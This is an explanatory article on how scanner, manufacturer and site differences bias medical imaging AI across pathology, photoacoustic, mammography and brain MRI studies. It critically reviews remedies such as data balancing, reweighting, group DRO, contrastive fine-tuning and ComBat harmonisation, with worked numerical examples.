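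Differences between centres become dangerous when the centre also predicts the label. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy ones. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) had earlier traced cancer classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues found that evening out the colours and adjusting the embeddings for each centre reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them.

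### Training on rescans to remove the scanner

Rescanned slides can also be used to train a model to ignore the scanner. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, uses a public collection of 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software aligned the images, so the same 16,278 locations can be identified in each image.

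In each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations under two combinations of scanner and stain. For a tile from the first combination, the network must find the tile from the same location among all 900 from the second. Leaving out some weights for tiles of similar tissue, the loss for one tile is

loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / sum over all 900 candidates of exp(s/τ)]

where s is the similarity between two embeddings, s₊ is the similarity to the correct match, and τ is a constant, 0.07. The loss falls as the correct match becomes more similar and the others less. All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising the scanner doesn't help. The training changes less than 5% as many numbers as the foundation model contains, and needs no diagnoses.

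The table shows results for seven models. "Scanner matching" is the share of tiles for which a model picked the same location in another scanner's image from 256 candidates. The tests involved scanners or stains that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

| Model | Robustness index, before | After | Scanner matching, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 85.8% | 99.5% |
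| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 93.9% | 99.7% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 75.2% | 99.1% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 75.8% | 99.7% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 85.4% | 99.1% |

In the "before" columns, Virchow has a higher robustness index than UNI2-h, which appears to be the model that Chai and colleagues call UNI-v2. But UNI2-h is much better at matching tiles across scanners, and in the sarcoma experiment it was UNI-v2 that kept its accuracy when the scanner changed. A model that copes well with differences between hospitals may therefore still be sensitive to scanners, though two models are too few to prove it.

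The gains should be discounted somewhat. The researchers used PathoROB scores to decide when to stop training, which favours the method on that benchmark. The scanner-matching test used the same tissue locations as the training, so it tested new scanners but not new tissue. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on PathoROB's tiles hardly changed. On separate benchmarks, the average AUC over 38 cancer classification tasks rose for all seven models, but calibration got worse for several of them, which is a concern because Thiringer and colleagues found the damage from scanners in calibration.

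*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to ten models, though its preprint had not described the training method by September 2026. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) leaves the foundation model unchanged and uses paired rescans to learn how a scanner shifts the embeddings. This correction reduced the distance between scanners' embeddings by 16% to 39%, but a smaller distance doesn't guarantee better diagnoses.

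Few studies would detect a calibration problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. Only 24.5% tested the adapted model on independent external data, and 1.4% reported on calibration or uncertainty. The review found no adaptation method that consistently outperformed the others.

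### Photoacoustic imaging: two machines of the same model

The two Hamamatsu scanners in Thiringer and colleagues' study produced images that looked identical to the eye. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) showed that even machines of the same model can differ enough for a network to tell them apart. Photoacoustic devices send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The four devices it examined differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane at the tip of the probe, and one had broken sensors that left streaks in the image.

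They then used calf images of 295 people, 142 of them healthy and 153 with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each person's images came from only one of two devices, so the researchers controlled for the device by choosing which people went into each dataset. Their test set had 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and health status.

Before training, the images were corrected in five steps, which included filling in for broken sensors, filtering out noise and aligning the depth of the skin. These steps reduced a measure of how strongly the images depended on the device from 0.440 to 0.189, on a scale of 0 to 1. A network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 from patches of 3 × 3 mm, about 1% of the image, when it could use all the recorded wavelengths. Cropping out the visibly damaged regions would therefore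 not have prevented a network from identifying the device.

To see when this matters, Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people, always with 48 per device and 48 with the disease. They varied only the correlation between device and disease, using the phi coefficient:

φ = (N₁D × N₂H − N₂D × N₁H) / √(N₁ × N₂ × N_D × N_H)

N₁D is the number of diseased people on device 1, N₂H is the number of healthy people on device 2, and so on. N₁ and N₂ are the totals for each device, and N_D and N_H are the totals for diseased and healthy people. At φ = 0, half the people on each device are diseased. At φ = −0.5, 12 of the 48 people on device 1 are diseased, compared with 36 of the 48 on device 2.

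The classifier trained at φ = −0.5 called too many people ill on device 2 and too few on device 1. Its specificity was 50 points lower on device 2 (95% confidence interval 19 to 75) and its sensitivity 31 points higher (0 to 62). One caption in the paper swaps the two devices, which doesn't fit the paper's definition of φ. The skew was visible at a correlation of 0.25, where 30 of the 48 people on one device were ill, compared with 18 of the 48 on the other. At a correlation of 1, the classifiers relied on the device alone.

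The researchers also derived how a classifier's results change with the correlation in the test data:

sensitivity at φ = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 2

specificity at φ = (1 − φ)/2 × specificity on device 1 + (1 + φ)/2 × specificity on device 2

Given the gaps above, sensitivity would be about 16 points lower and specificity 25 points lower on test data with φ = +0.5 than on test data with φ = −0.5, the value in the training data. An analyst can calculate this from one balanced test set, without collecting data from new patients.

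Training at φ = 0 removed most of the skew. The remaining gaps between devices were 7 points in specificity and 13 in sensitivity, neither distinguishable from chance. But with 16 people in each group, the confidence interval for the sensitivity gap ran from −19 to 44 points, so the test couldn't rule out a sizeable bias. Balancing also meant leaving people out of an already small dataset.

Only one of the two devices was a version with European safety approval (the CE mark), so some of the difference may come from the version. The same correlation could also arise on a single device if a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers months later, because sensors wear out and software changes.

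## Breast density: training on equal shares from each manufacturer

The photoacoustic researchers had only two devices, so they could balance their data by leaving people out. But a national screening programme uses several makes of machine, and an archive may hold many times more images from one make than from another. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) tested an obvious remedy on British mammograms, which was to train on the same number of women from each manufacturer.

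Hickman and colleagues trained networks to judge breast density, the share of the breast that consists of glandular and fibrous tissue instead of fat. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray, and women with dense breasts also have a higher risk of cancer, so a screening programme might offer them a further scan. A commercial program called Volpara calculates density from the raw mammogram, using a physical model of how X-rays pass through tissue. The networks learned to reproduce Volpara's classification from the processed image, the only one that most clinics keep. Breasts counted as dense if Volpara measured their density above 9.37%, the cutoff for the densest quarter of women in the study. None of the women had cancer, and all came from OPTIMAM, the database that supplied the British exams in the two-country study.

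### Near-perfect on one make, near chance on another

The researchers trained three networks of the same design, each on images from 2,169 women. They used only Hologic images for the first, only GE images for the second, and equal shares from Hologic, GE and Siemens (723 women each) for the third. The archive held too few Siemens exams to train a Siemens-only network. The test sets contained 540 women for Hologic, 540 for GE, 395 for Siemens and 552 for an equal mixture.

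The Hologic network had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic images, and the GE network had 0.97 on GE images. The Hologic network's AUC was 0.90 on Siemens images but only 0.56 on GE images, and the GE network's was 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes. This failure is worse than the threshold problem in the head CT experiment because the Hologic network ranked women scanned on GE machines almost at random, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

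Hologic and Siemens machines both use amorphous selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while GE uses a caesium iodide phosphor with 100-micrometre pixels. That may be why the Hologic network performed adequately on Siemens images. Each company also has its own processing software, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the software from that of the detector.

The mixed network did about as well as the Hologic network on Hologic images and better than both single-make networks on Siemens images. On GE images it did better than the Hologic network but worse than the GE network. A statistical test across the four test sets gave a 96% probability that the mixed network was better overall than the GE network, but only a 75% probability that it was better than the Hologic network. Both probabilities are inflated, because one test set had the same mix of manufacturers as the mixed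 network's training data and another came from Siemens, whose images neither single-make network was trained on.

To check that these gaps weren't due to the particular women in the training sets, Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic networks on separate groups of women. Their AUCs on the Hologic test set ranged only from 0.974 to 0.982. This shows that results are stable on a familiar make, but not on an unfamiliar one, where networks can vary much more. When Guo and colleagues trained networks ten times on GE scans to find head and neck tumours, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.010 on GE scans and 0.056 on other makes.

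Hickman and colleagues report sensitivity only for test sets that matched the training data (87% to 90%), so it is unclear whether the Hologic network classified too many or too few women scanned on GE machines as having dense breasts.

### A third as many GE women

Hickman and colleagues fixed the total at 2,169 women, so their mixed network had no extra data, unlike the mixed head CT networks. Its gains therefore came from the variety of its images.

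Because the total number of women in the training set was fixed, the mixed network was trained on only a third as many women scanned on GE machines as the GE network was. Its weaker result on GE images could come from mixing manufacturers or from having fewer GE images. A GE-only network trained on 723 women would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The mixed network did well on Hologic images with the same reduced number of women, perhaps because the similar Siemens images made up for some of the missing Hologic ones.

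A developer also has no reason to keep the total number of training images fixed. A useful experiment would compare a mixed network trained on every available image with separate networks for each manufacturer. Hickman and colleagues suggest that a larger share of GE images might close the gap, but they didn't test it.

### One density cut-off for three groups of women

Equal numbers of women from each make didn't give equal numbers of dense breasts:

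| | Hologic | GE | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59.7 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| Average thickness of the compressed breast | 56.5 mm | 58.4 mm | 52.4 mm |
| Average density | 7.72% | 7.23% | 8.86% |
| Density at which the densest quarter begins | 9.37% | 9.05% | 11.5% |

With a cut-off of 9.37%, a quarter of the women scanned on Hologic machines counted as dense, and slightly fewer of those scanned on GE machines. Half the women scanned on Siemens machines had a density above 6.87% and a quarter above 11.5%, so probably about a third counted as dense. The mixed training set was therefore balanced by manufacturer, but scanner and label were still mildly correlated. A network could reduce its errors slightly by giving every Siemens image a higher score.

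It isn't clear whether the women scanned on Siemens machines really had denser breasts. They were older, and density usually falls with age, but their breasts were thinner. In *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images*, Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap at three screening centres in Flanders, again using Volpara. The cut-off for the densest 10% of women was 16.1% on Siemens machines, 13.6% on GE and 13.8% on Hologic. They assumed that the three centres, all within 50 km of each other, served similar women, and proposed a separate cut-off for each make so that each selects the same share.

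In Norway, the difference between manufacturers was the reverse of that in Flanders. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*, the program Transpara put 3.3% of 100,000 Siemens exams and 6.7% of 100,000 Hologic exams in its highest density category. In Flanders, a different program, Volpara, had put 13.4% of Siemens exams and 9.4% of Hologic exams in its own highest category. The difference between manufacturers therefore depends on the density software, the women screened or both.

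Separate cut-offs for each manufacturer would have removed the correlation from Hickman and colleagues' mixed set, and they make sense if the differences come from measurement. But if the women scanned on Siemens machines truly had denser breasts, separate cut-offs would have mislabelled some of them, because a density of 10% would count as dense on a GE or Hologic machine but not on a Siemens one. Comparing women of the same age and breast thickness scanned on different makes of machine would help show which explanation is right.

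### A separate model for each manufacturer

Hickman and colleagues took the mixed network's weakness on GE images as a sign that a tailored model for each manufacturer would be ideal. Some of the same researchers later worked on a project that took this approach. In *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density*, Ellis, Gomes and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on 27,720 Hologic, 9,641 Siemens and 4,891 GE exams from OPTIMAM. These networks estimated density as a number instead of sorting women into two classes. Their estimates had a correlation with Volpara's of 0.974 for Hologic, 0.965 for Siemens and 0.954 for GE.

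The ranking follows the amount of training data, but this doesn't fully explain it, because differences between makes remained when Ellis and colleagues matched the dataset sizes. They judged a single model for all makes impractical because the amount of data and the look of the images varied so much between makes. They didn't train one for comparison, so their results show that separate models can work well, not that they beat a pooled model.

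Separate models also have drawbacks. Each needs enough training data, which is hardest to find for the manufacturers whose predictions most need improving. Nearly half of the GE training exams dated from 2014 and very few from after 2019, so the GE model may not suit machines with newer software. Ellis and colleagues also warn that applying one risk threshold to the raw outputs of different models could give inconsistent results, and they supply a line of best fit for converting each model's output to Volpara's scale.

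Training a separate model for each scanner doesn't remove a scanner-label correlation either. In the 1,000-scan example, a model trained only on scanner A would still give the patient with the faint shadow an 89% probability of disease instead of the correct 33%. Each model would need its own correction for prevalence.

### Undersampling, oversampling and weighting

The best way to balance a dataset is to collect more scans from the underrepresented manufacturer, as long as they include both diseased and healthy patients. If developers can't do this, they have to change how training uses the existing scans. They usually do so by cell, which is a combination of one scanner and one label. The 1,000-scan example has four cells, two with 400 scans and two with 100.

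Undersampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. Here it keeps 100 scans from each cell and throws away 600 of the 1,000.

Oversampling keeps every scan but draws from each cell equally often, so training repeats the scans in small cells. A scan from a cell of 100 comes up four times as often as one from a cell of 400. The two-country mammogram study used this method with country as the attribute. However, a network trained this way may memorise the few patients whose scans are repeated.

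Weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies each scan's contribution to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight in a form that also works for resampling:

weight = P(label) × P(scanner) / P(label, scanner)

The numerator is the share of scans a cell would have if label and scanner were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the example, half the scans are diseased and half come from scanner A, so each cell should have 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the scans. The large cells have 40%, so their weight is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. The small cells have 10%, so their weight is 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5.

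| Cell | Scans | After undersampling | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, diseased | 400 | 100 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Scanner A, healthy | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Scanner B, diseased | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Scanner B, healthy | 400 | 100 | 0.625 | 250 |

After weighting, disease prevalence is 50% on both scanners. The rule "A means diseased, B means healthy" is right for only half of the weighted total, so a network gains nothing by recognising the scanner. The faint shadow now gives odds of 2 to 1 on either machine. The clinic's prevalence is 20%, so the standard correction divides the odds by four and gives 33%, which is correct on both scanners. Before weighting, the same correction gave 67% on A and 11% on B.

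With these weights, an average over the 1,000 scans is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 640. That is still more precise than an average over the 400 scans that undersampling leaves.

Training on equal shares from each manufacturer would have changed nothing here, because each scanner already supplied 500 scans. Schrouff and colleagues point out that balancing the labels alone, or the scanners alone, doesn't make the two independent. The weights, however, don't correct a shortage of scans from one manufacturer. In the other example from the start, with 950 scans from one manufacturer and 50 from another and disease in a fifth of each, label and scanner are already unrelated, so every weight is 1 and the rarer manufacturer stays rare. Oversampling by cell would change that, but it would show each of the 10 diseased scans from the rarer manufacturer 19 times as often as each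 of the 190 from the common one.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using two collections of photographs and two of text, each with a known misleading attribute. Averaged over the four collections, accuracy in the cell where each network did worst was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.8% with undersampling and 78.4% with oversampling by cell. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying undersampling first, because it is the fastest and remains stable over long training runs.

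They also found that knowing the attribute matters most when choosing between trained networks. Every method lost at least 10 points when they chose by average accuracy instead of accuracy in the worst cell. For scanners, this means a developer should keep a validation set that records the make for every image and includes enough diseased and healthy patients from each make.

### Training for the worst cell

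Weights fixed in advance can't respond to how well a network is learning each cell. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a simple objective, which is to choose the network that minimises

the largest value, over all cells, of the average loss in that cell

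The program tracks the loss in each cell and gives more weight to cells where it is high, so those cells have more influence on the next adjustments to the network.

Suppose that in the 1,000-scan example, a network can use either only the scanner or only signs of disease that give the right answer for 70% of patients in every cell. The scanner rule is wrong for 20% of the training scans and the disease signs for 30%, so ordinary training produces a network that uses the scanner. But the scanner rule is wrong for every healthy patient on A and every diseased patient on B, so its worst-cell error is 100%. The worst-cell error for the disease signs is only 30%, so group DRO produces a network that uses them instead.

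Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training photograph correctly. The loss was then close to zero in every cell, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Accuracy on new photographs in the worst cell was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO.

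A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from memorising the training data. Under this penalty, worst-cell accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO, compared with 37.8% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% with ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Group DRO also had the highest average in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, at 80.5%. Its lead came from one of the text datasets, and undersampling did about as well on the photographs. A developer of scanner software therefore has little reason to start with group DRO, which is more complicated.

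### Balancing the wrong attribute

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a developer balances by the wrong groups. In one of its four datasets, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The researchers selected the images so that a pacemaker correctly predicted the label 87.5% of the time, and more often in one sex than in the other. An uncorrected network was 90% accurate on images with this correlation and 66% accurate on images without it.

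Balancing by pacemaker and label together improved results on the images without the correlation. Balancing by pacemaker alone, which is equivalent to taking equal numbers of scans from each manufacturer, tended to do worse than no correction. Balancing by sex also tended to do worse than no correction. The networks' accuracy differed between men and women, but the pacemaker correlation had caused much of that difference. In 10 of 16 experiments across the four datasets, balancing by an attribute of this kind reduced accuracy on new data.

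A difference in accuracy between two makes of scanner is therefore not a good enough reason by itself to balance by make. The difference might come from the wards where each machine is used, as in the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai. Mistakes in the records matter less. Wrong group labels on up to 10% of the images did little harm to group DRO or to resampling by cell, which is closely related to undersampling. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on DICOM headers.

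### Empty cells and unrecorded differences

Reweighting cannot correct for a combination of label and manufacturer that has no training scans. If a make has no healthy patients in the training data, P(label, scanner) is zero for that combination and the weight is undefined. The early COVID-19 collections had two such empty combinations. Reweighting also cannot help when a manufacturer is missing altogether, because there are no scans to weight. The Hologic network scored 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which shows how much its performance on a missing make can depend on how closely that make's images resemble the training images.

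Balancing also corrects only for attributes that someone has recorded. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as high or low, after adding a coloured strip to each image that usually matched the answer. Balancing by colour and answer raised accuracy from 72% to 88% on images where the strip no longer predicted the answer, and from 38% to 84% in the worst-performing group.

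They then added a second clue, a green cross in one corner or the other, and again balanced the data only by the strip. The network was 77% accurate on its balanced training distribution but 65% accurate once neither clue predicted the answer. In a scanner dataset, the version of the processing software could be a similar second clue, still predicting disease after the manufacturers were balanced.

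Balancing failed most severely when the strip's colour depended on both the answer and the other factor, which mixed the true signal and the misleading cue in a single feature. Accuracy in the worst cell was then almost zero. Something similar could happen if one manufacturer's sharpening filter changed how the tumours themselves looked, though such a feature would mislead a network less cleanly than the strip did in the digit experiment.

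### How much data from the new make is enough?

Guo and colleagues' mixing experiment, in which the share made little difference on CT, also covered prostate MRI. There, only the networks trained on one of the two groups of makes improved noticeably as the share of scans from the test make rose. The paper is inconsistent about which group this was. Its main results show Siemens-trained networks failing on other makes, with an AUC of 0.505, but its text on mixing describes them as the ones that transferred well.

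Across all their datasets, changing the scanner manufacturer lowered AUC by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and about 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to how standardised each type of scan is. In MRI, timing settings and the angle of the radio pulse directly change the contrast between tissues, and these settings vary between scanners. CT settings are more uniform. Chest X-rays fall in between because the energy and dose of the beam vary.

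The explanation is plausible, but the ranking is based on few datasets: two for MRI, one for X-ray and four for CT. Comparing two networks on the same test scans is also more informative than comparing one network on two sets of scans, because one manufacturer's scans may be harder to read. In the same-scan comparison, training on scans from a manufacturer other than the one tested lowered AUC by 0.13 and 0.19 for prostate MRI, but by only 0.03 and 0.04 for breast MRI, which is no more than for some of the CT tasks. The large MRI average therefore comes mainly from one collection of prostate scans from three Dutch centres.

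The number of scanner types in the training data may matter, as well as each type's share. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes a training method that aims to make a pathology model's results agree across scanners. The researchers trained with two, three, four, five and six scanner types, and always tested on all six. Agreement improved with each type added, and three types were enough for a 27% improvement over the uncorrected model.

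Menezes, Queiroz and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies in *Scanner‐agnostic artificial intelligence approach for fast bone scintigraphy*, which trains a network to restore full quality to bone scans made in half the usual time. In a bone scan, a gamma camera records radiation from a tracer injected into the patient. Of the study's 3,635 scans, 67.8% came from one GE camera model and only 70 from the rarest, a Siemens model. The researchers sampled scans from the rarer cameras more often and added rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of them. Three physicians then rated the restored images from 60 new patients, 20 of whom had been scanned on a Philips camera that was absent from the training data. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, against 4.5 for standard scans. The paper includes no formal comparison with a baseline, so it's unclear how much the balancing contributed,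 or whether the network would have worked on the Philips scans without it.

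## Brain MRI: harmonising images and training the model to ignore the scanner

Balancing and weighting change how much each scan counts in training, but they don't remove the differences between scanners from the images. Harmonisation tries to remove those differences from the images, or from measurements taken from them. Adversarial training leaves the images unchanged and penalises the network when the scanner can be identified from its features. Researchers have also tried both methods on liver scans, but much of the work is on brain MRI, where studies often pool scans from dozens of hospitals.

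### Four collections, three manufacturers

Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) measured the problem and then tried a standard correction in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*. They used 3,576 scans from GE, Philips and Siemens machines, taken from two phases of ADNI (a study of Alzheimer's disease), PPMI (Parkinson's disease) and CALSNIC2 (a Canadian study of ALS). Many people had several scans, so the researchers put all of each person's scans in either the training set or the test set.

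Three networks identified the manufacturer with over 98% accuracy on three of the collections, and with 93% to 96% accuracy on PPMI. Kushol and colleagues then trained networks on one manufacturer's scans to tell patients from healthy people, and tested them on scans from the other two manufacturers. The table gives the accuracy of their best network, averaged over the three choices of training manufacturer. Mild cognitive impairment is a stage between healthy ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

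| Task | Same make | Other two makes | Other two makes, after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (ADNI1) | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| Alzheimer's disease (ADNI2) | 89% | 79% | 67% |
| Mild cognitive impairment (ADNI1) | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Parkinson's disease (PPMI) | 81% | 63% | 61% |
| ALS (CALSNIC2) | 80% | 64% | 63% |

The averages combine results that vary by manufacturer. On ADNI1, the network trained on GE scans to detect Alzheimer's disease was 86% accurate on both GE and the other makes, while the accuracy of the one trained on Philips scans fell from 85% on Philips to 71% on the other makes.

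The Parkinson's loss is probably exaggerated. PPMI had only 34 scans of healthy people from GE machines and 33 from Philips, but more than 100 scans of patients from each. The researchers added healthy people from ADNI2, who were about 75 on average, while PPMI's patients were about 62. A network could therefore classify many of the controls correctly by recognising an older brain or the look of another study's scans. The best network's accuracy within one make was 88% for GE and 82% for Philips, but 72% for Siemens, which needed few added controls. Kushol and colleagues also suspected this cause. If they are right, some of the drop on other makes came from losing a shortcut unrelated to the manufacturer.

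Training on all three makes together gave about the same accuracy as training on one, but used roughly three times as many scans. When the researchers cut the mixture to a third of its size, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. For a fixed number of scans, training on several makes lowered accuracy here, whereas Hickman and colleagues' mixed network showed no such loss on Hologic mammograms.

### ComBat's shift and scale

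ComBat, the method from the throat cancer study, began as a correction for genetics experiments in which samples processed in different batches gave different readings. In brain imaging its usual input is a list of measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) in each region. For each measurement it assumes

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here y is one person's reading, α is the overall average, and Xβ is the expected effect of that person's covariates, such as age and sex. The scanner contributes a shift γ and a scale δ. The remainder, ε, is ordinary variation between people plus noise. ComBat estimates these terms and then removes the scanner's two:

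harmonised y = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

Suppose the average cortex is 2.5 mm thick and the people scanned on A and B are the same age, so Xβ can be ignored. ComBat estimates that scanner A reads 0.1 mm too high with a scale of 0.8, and that scanner B reads 0.1 mm too low with a scale of 1.2. A reading of 2.76 mm on A becomes (2.76 − 2.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 + 2.5 = 2.70 mm. A reading of 2.16 mm on B becomes (2.16 − 2.5 + 0.1) / 1.2 + 2.5 = 2.30 mm. If the people scanned on B were older, their cortex would be thinner because of age, and the age term would keep ComBat from attributing that difference to the scanner.

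A hospital may supply only ten scans, which is too few to estimate a separate shift for each of a hundred measurements. ComBat therefore assumes that one scanner's shifts cluster around a common value, and it pulls each estimate towards that value:

shift used = (nτ² × raw shift + s² × average shift) / (nτ² + s²)

In this formula, n is the number of scans, τ² is how much the shifts vary from one measurement to another, and s² is how much individual readings vary on that scanner. With n = 10, τ² = 0.1 and s² = 1, a raw shift of 0.8 on a scanner whose average shift is 0.2 becomes 0.5. With 200 scans, it would become 0.77. ComBat treats the scales in a similar way.

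### Why ComBat didn't help

Kushol and colleagues applied ComBat to whole images, treating each of about 7 million voxels (3D pixels) as a separate measurement. They used the standard version because a newer variant left the images blurred and distorted. They trained four networks on scans from one make at a time, for five tasks and three makes, and compared accuracy on the other makes before and after harmonisation. Accuracy improved in 13 of the 60 comparisons, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 41, and the average dropped from 67.7% to 65.0%. The only consistent gain was for Parkinson's networks trained on Siemens scans, all four of which improved.

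They suggest that ComBat doesn't suit whole images, and this seems right. A scanner that blurs an image changes how neighbouring voxels relate to each other, which a shift and a scale for each voxel can't undo. After ComBat, small details also disappeared from the cortex, which Alzheimer's disease thins. They gave each manufacturer only one shift and one scale per voxel, although each manufacturer's scans in ADNI1 came from several models at two magnetic field strengths. They tested the harmonised images only across manufacturers. Without a test within the same manufacturer, it's hard to say whether ComBat failed to remove the manufacturer's trace or damaged the signs of disease.

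ComBat has a better record on measurements than on images. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* tested it on people scanned on several machines and found that it performed robustly. However, the structural measurements in that study showed no significant scanner effect to correct before harmonisation. This is consistent with networks identifying the manufacturer almost perfectly, because an image contains far more information than a list of volumes and thicknesses.

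Harmonising image intensities alone seems to do little to stop a network from identifying the site of a scan. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, a network identified the site of a brain scan with 85% accuracy both before and after the researchers harmonised the intensities. Accuracy was 54% from maps of brain shape alone, so brain shape also differed between sites.

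### Patients on one scanner, controls on another

ComBat assumes that the people scanned on each scanner are alike after adjusting for the covariates. Suppose instead that 90% of the people scanned on scanner A are ill, compared with 10% on scanner B. The disease thins the cortex from 2.5 to 2.2 mm, and scanner A overestimates thickness by 0.1 mm. The two scanners have the same number of people and the same scale.

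| | Ill, scanner A | Healthy, scanner A | Ill, scanner B | Healthy, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True thickness | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Reading | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| After ComBat without the diagnosis | 2.37 | 2.67 | 2.13 | 2.43 |

The average reading on A is 0.14 mm lower than on B because most people scanned on A are ill. ComBat treats this difference as a scanner effect and raises A's readings, which were already too high. This makes the real scanner effect worse, so two people with identical brains, one scanned on each machine, now get readings 0.24 mm apart instead of 0.1 mm. The measured average gap between patients and healthy people halves from 0.22 to 0.11 mm, although the true gap is 0.3 mm.

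Giving ComBat the diagnosis as a covariate corrects this, as *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Hippocampal Atrophy, Not Cortical Thinning* did with cognitive status. ComBat then compares ill people with ill people and healthy people with healthy people, and recovers the true shift of 0.1 mm. The estimate depends mainly on the few healthy people scanned on A and the few ill people scanned on B, so 1,000 scans give about as much precision as 360 would in a balanced study.

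If every patient is scanned on A and every healthy person on B, the readings are 2.3 and 2.5 mm. The disease could lower the reading by 0.3 mm while A reads 0.1 mm higher than B. The disease could also account for the full 0.2 mm with no scanner shift, or A could read 0.2 mm lower than B with no disease effect. These scans alone cannot show which explanation is correct. ComBat removes the whole difference if it is not given the diagnosis. If it is given the diagnosis, it has no basis for dividing the difference between scanner and disease, and may leave all of it in place.

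Kushol and colleagues gave ComBat only age and sex, not diagnosis. In ADNI2, patients made up between 37% and 50% of each manufacturer's scans. With a gap of at most 13 percentage points, leaving out diagnosis would have shifted one manufacturer's scans relative to another's by at most about an eighth of the disease effect, so it probably isn't the main reason for their result.

Using the diagnosis to harmonise scans also creates a problem in a clinic, because a new patient's diagnosis is what the software is supposed to provide. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns of circular reasoning when researchers remove site effects, and mentions a method that builds ComBat into the training pipeline to prevent information leakage.

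As with the pneumonia X-rays, the accuracy of a model that uses only the site shows how bad the confounding is. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, such models predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with 66.0% accuracy and autism with 55.0%, while models that used the MRI scans reached 67.4% and 64.3%. The paper calls both MRI figures much higher, which is fair for autism, but the gain for ADHD was only 1.4 points.

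### Is a Parkinson's classifier a hidden site classifier?

Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, asked whether a network trained on such a mixture had learned the disease. They had 1,880 scans from 41 sites and 19 scanner models, with 867 patients and 1,013 healthy people. Some sites had supplied only healthy people. Their network detected Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy. They then froze it and retrained only its last layer to predict something else. The frozen features gave the scanner model with 79% accuracy, the site with 71% and the person's sex with 75%. (The last figure is weak, since 65% of the people in the test set were men.)

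They also estimated that about a quarter of the link between true and predicted diagnosis passed through the scanner predicted from the features, and about half through the predicted site. This suggests that the network relied on scanner and site, but the same features fed every classifier, so some overlap would appear even if it did not. Site also carries real medical information, because PPMI recruited mainly newly diagnosed patients and other centres did not.

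Testing on a held-out site gives more direct evidence. University of Michigan's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data* reports a talk by Matthias Wilms, one of the researchers. Clinicians had looked at saliency maps, seen the brain regions they expected, and said they trusted the system. When the team then left one site out of training, accuracy at that site dropped.

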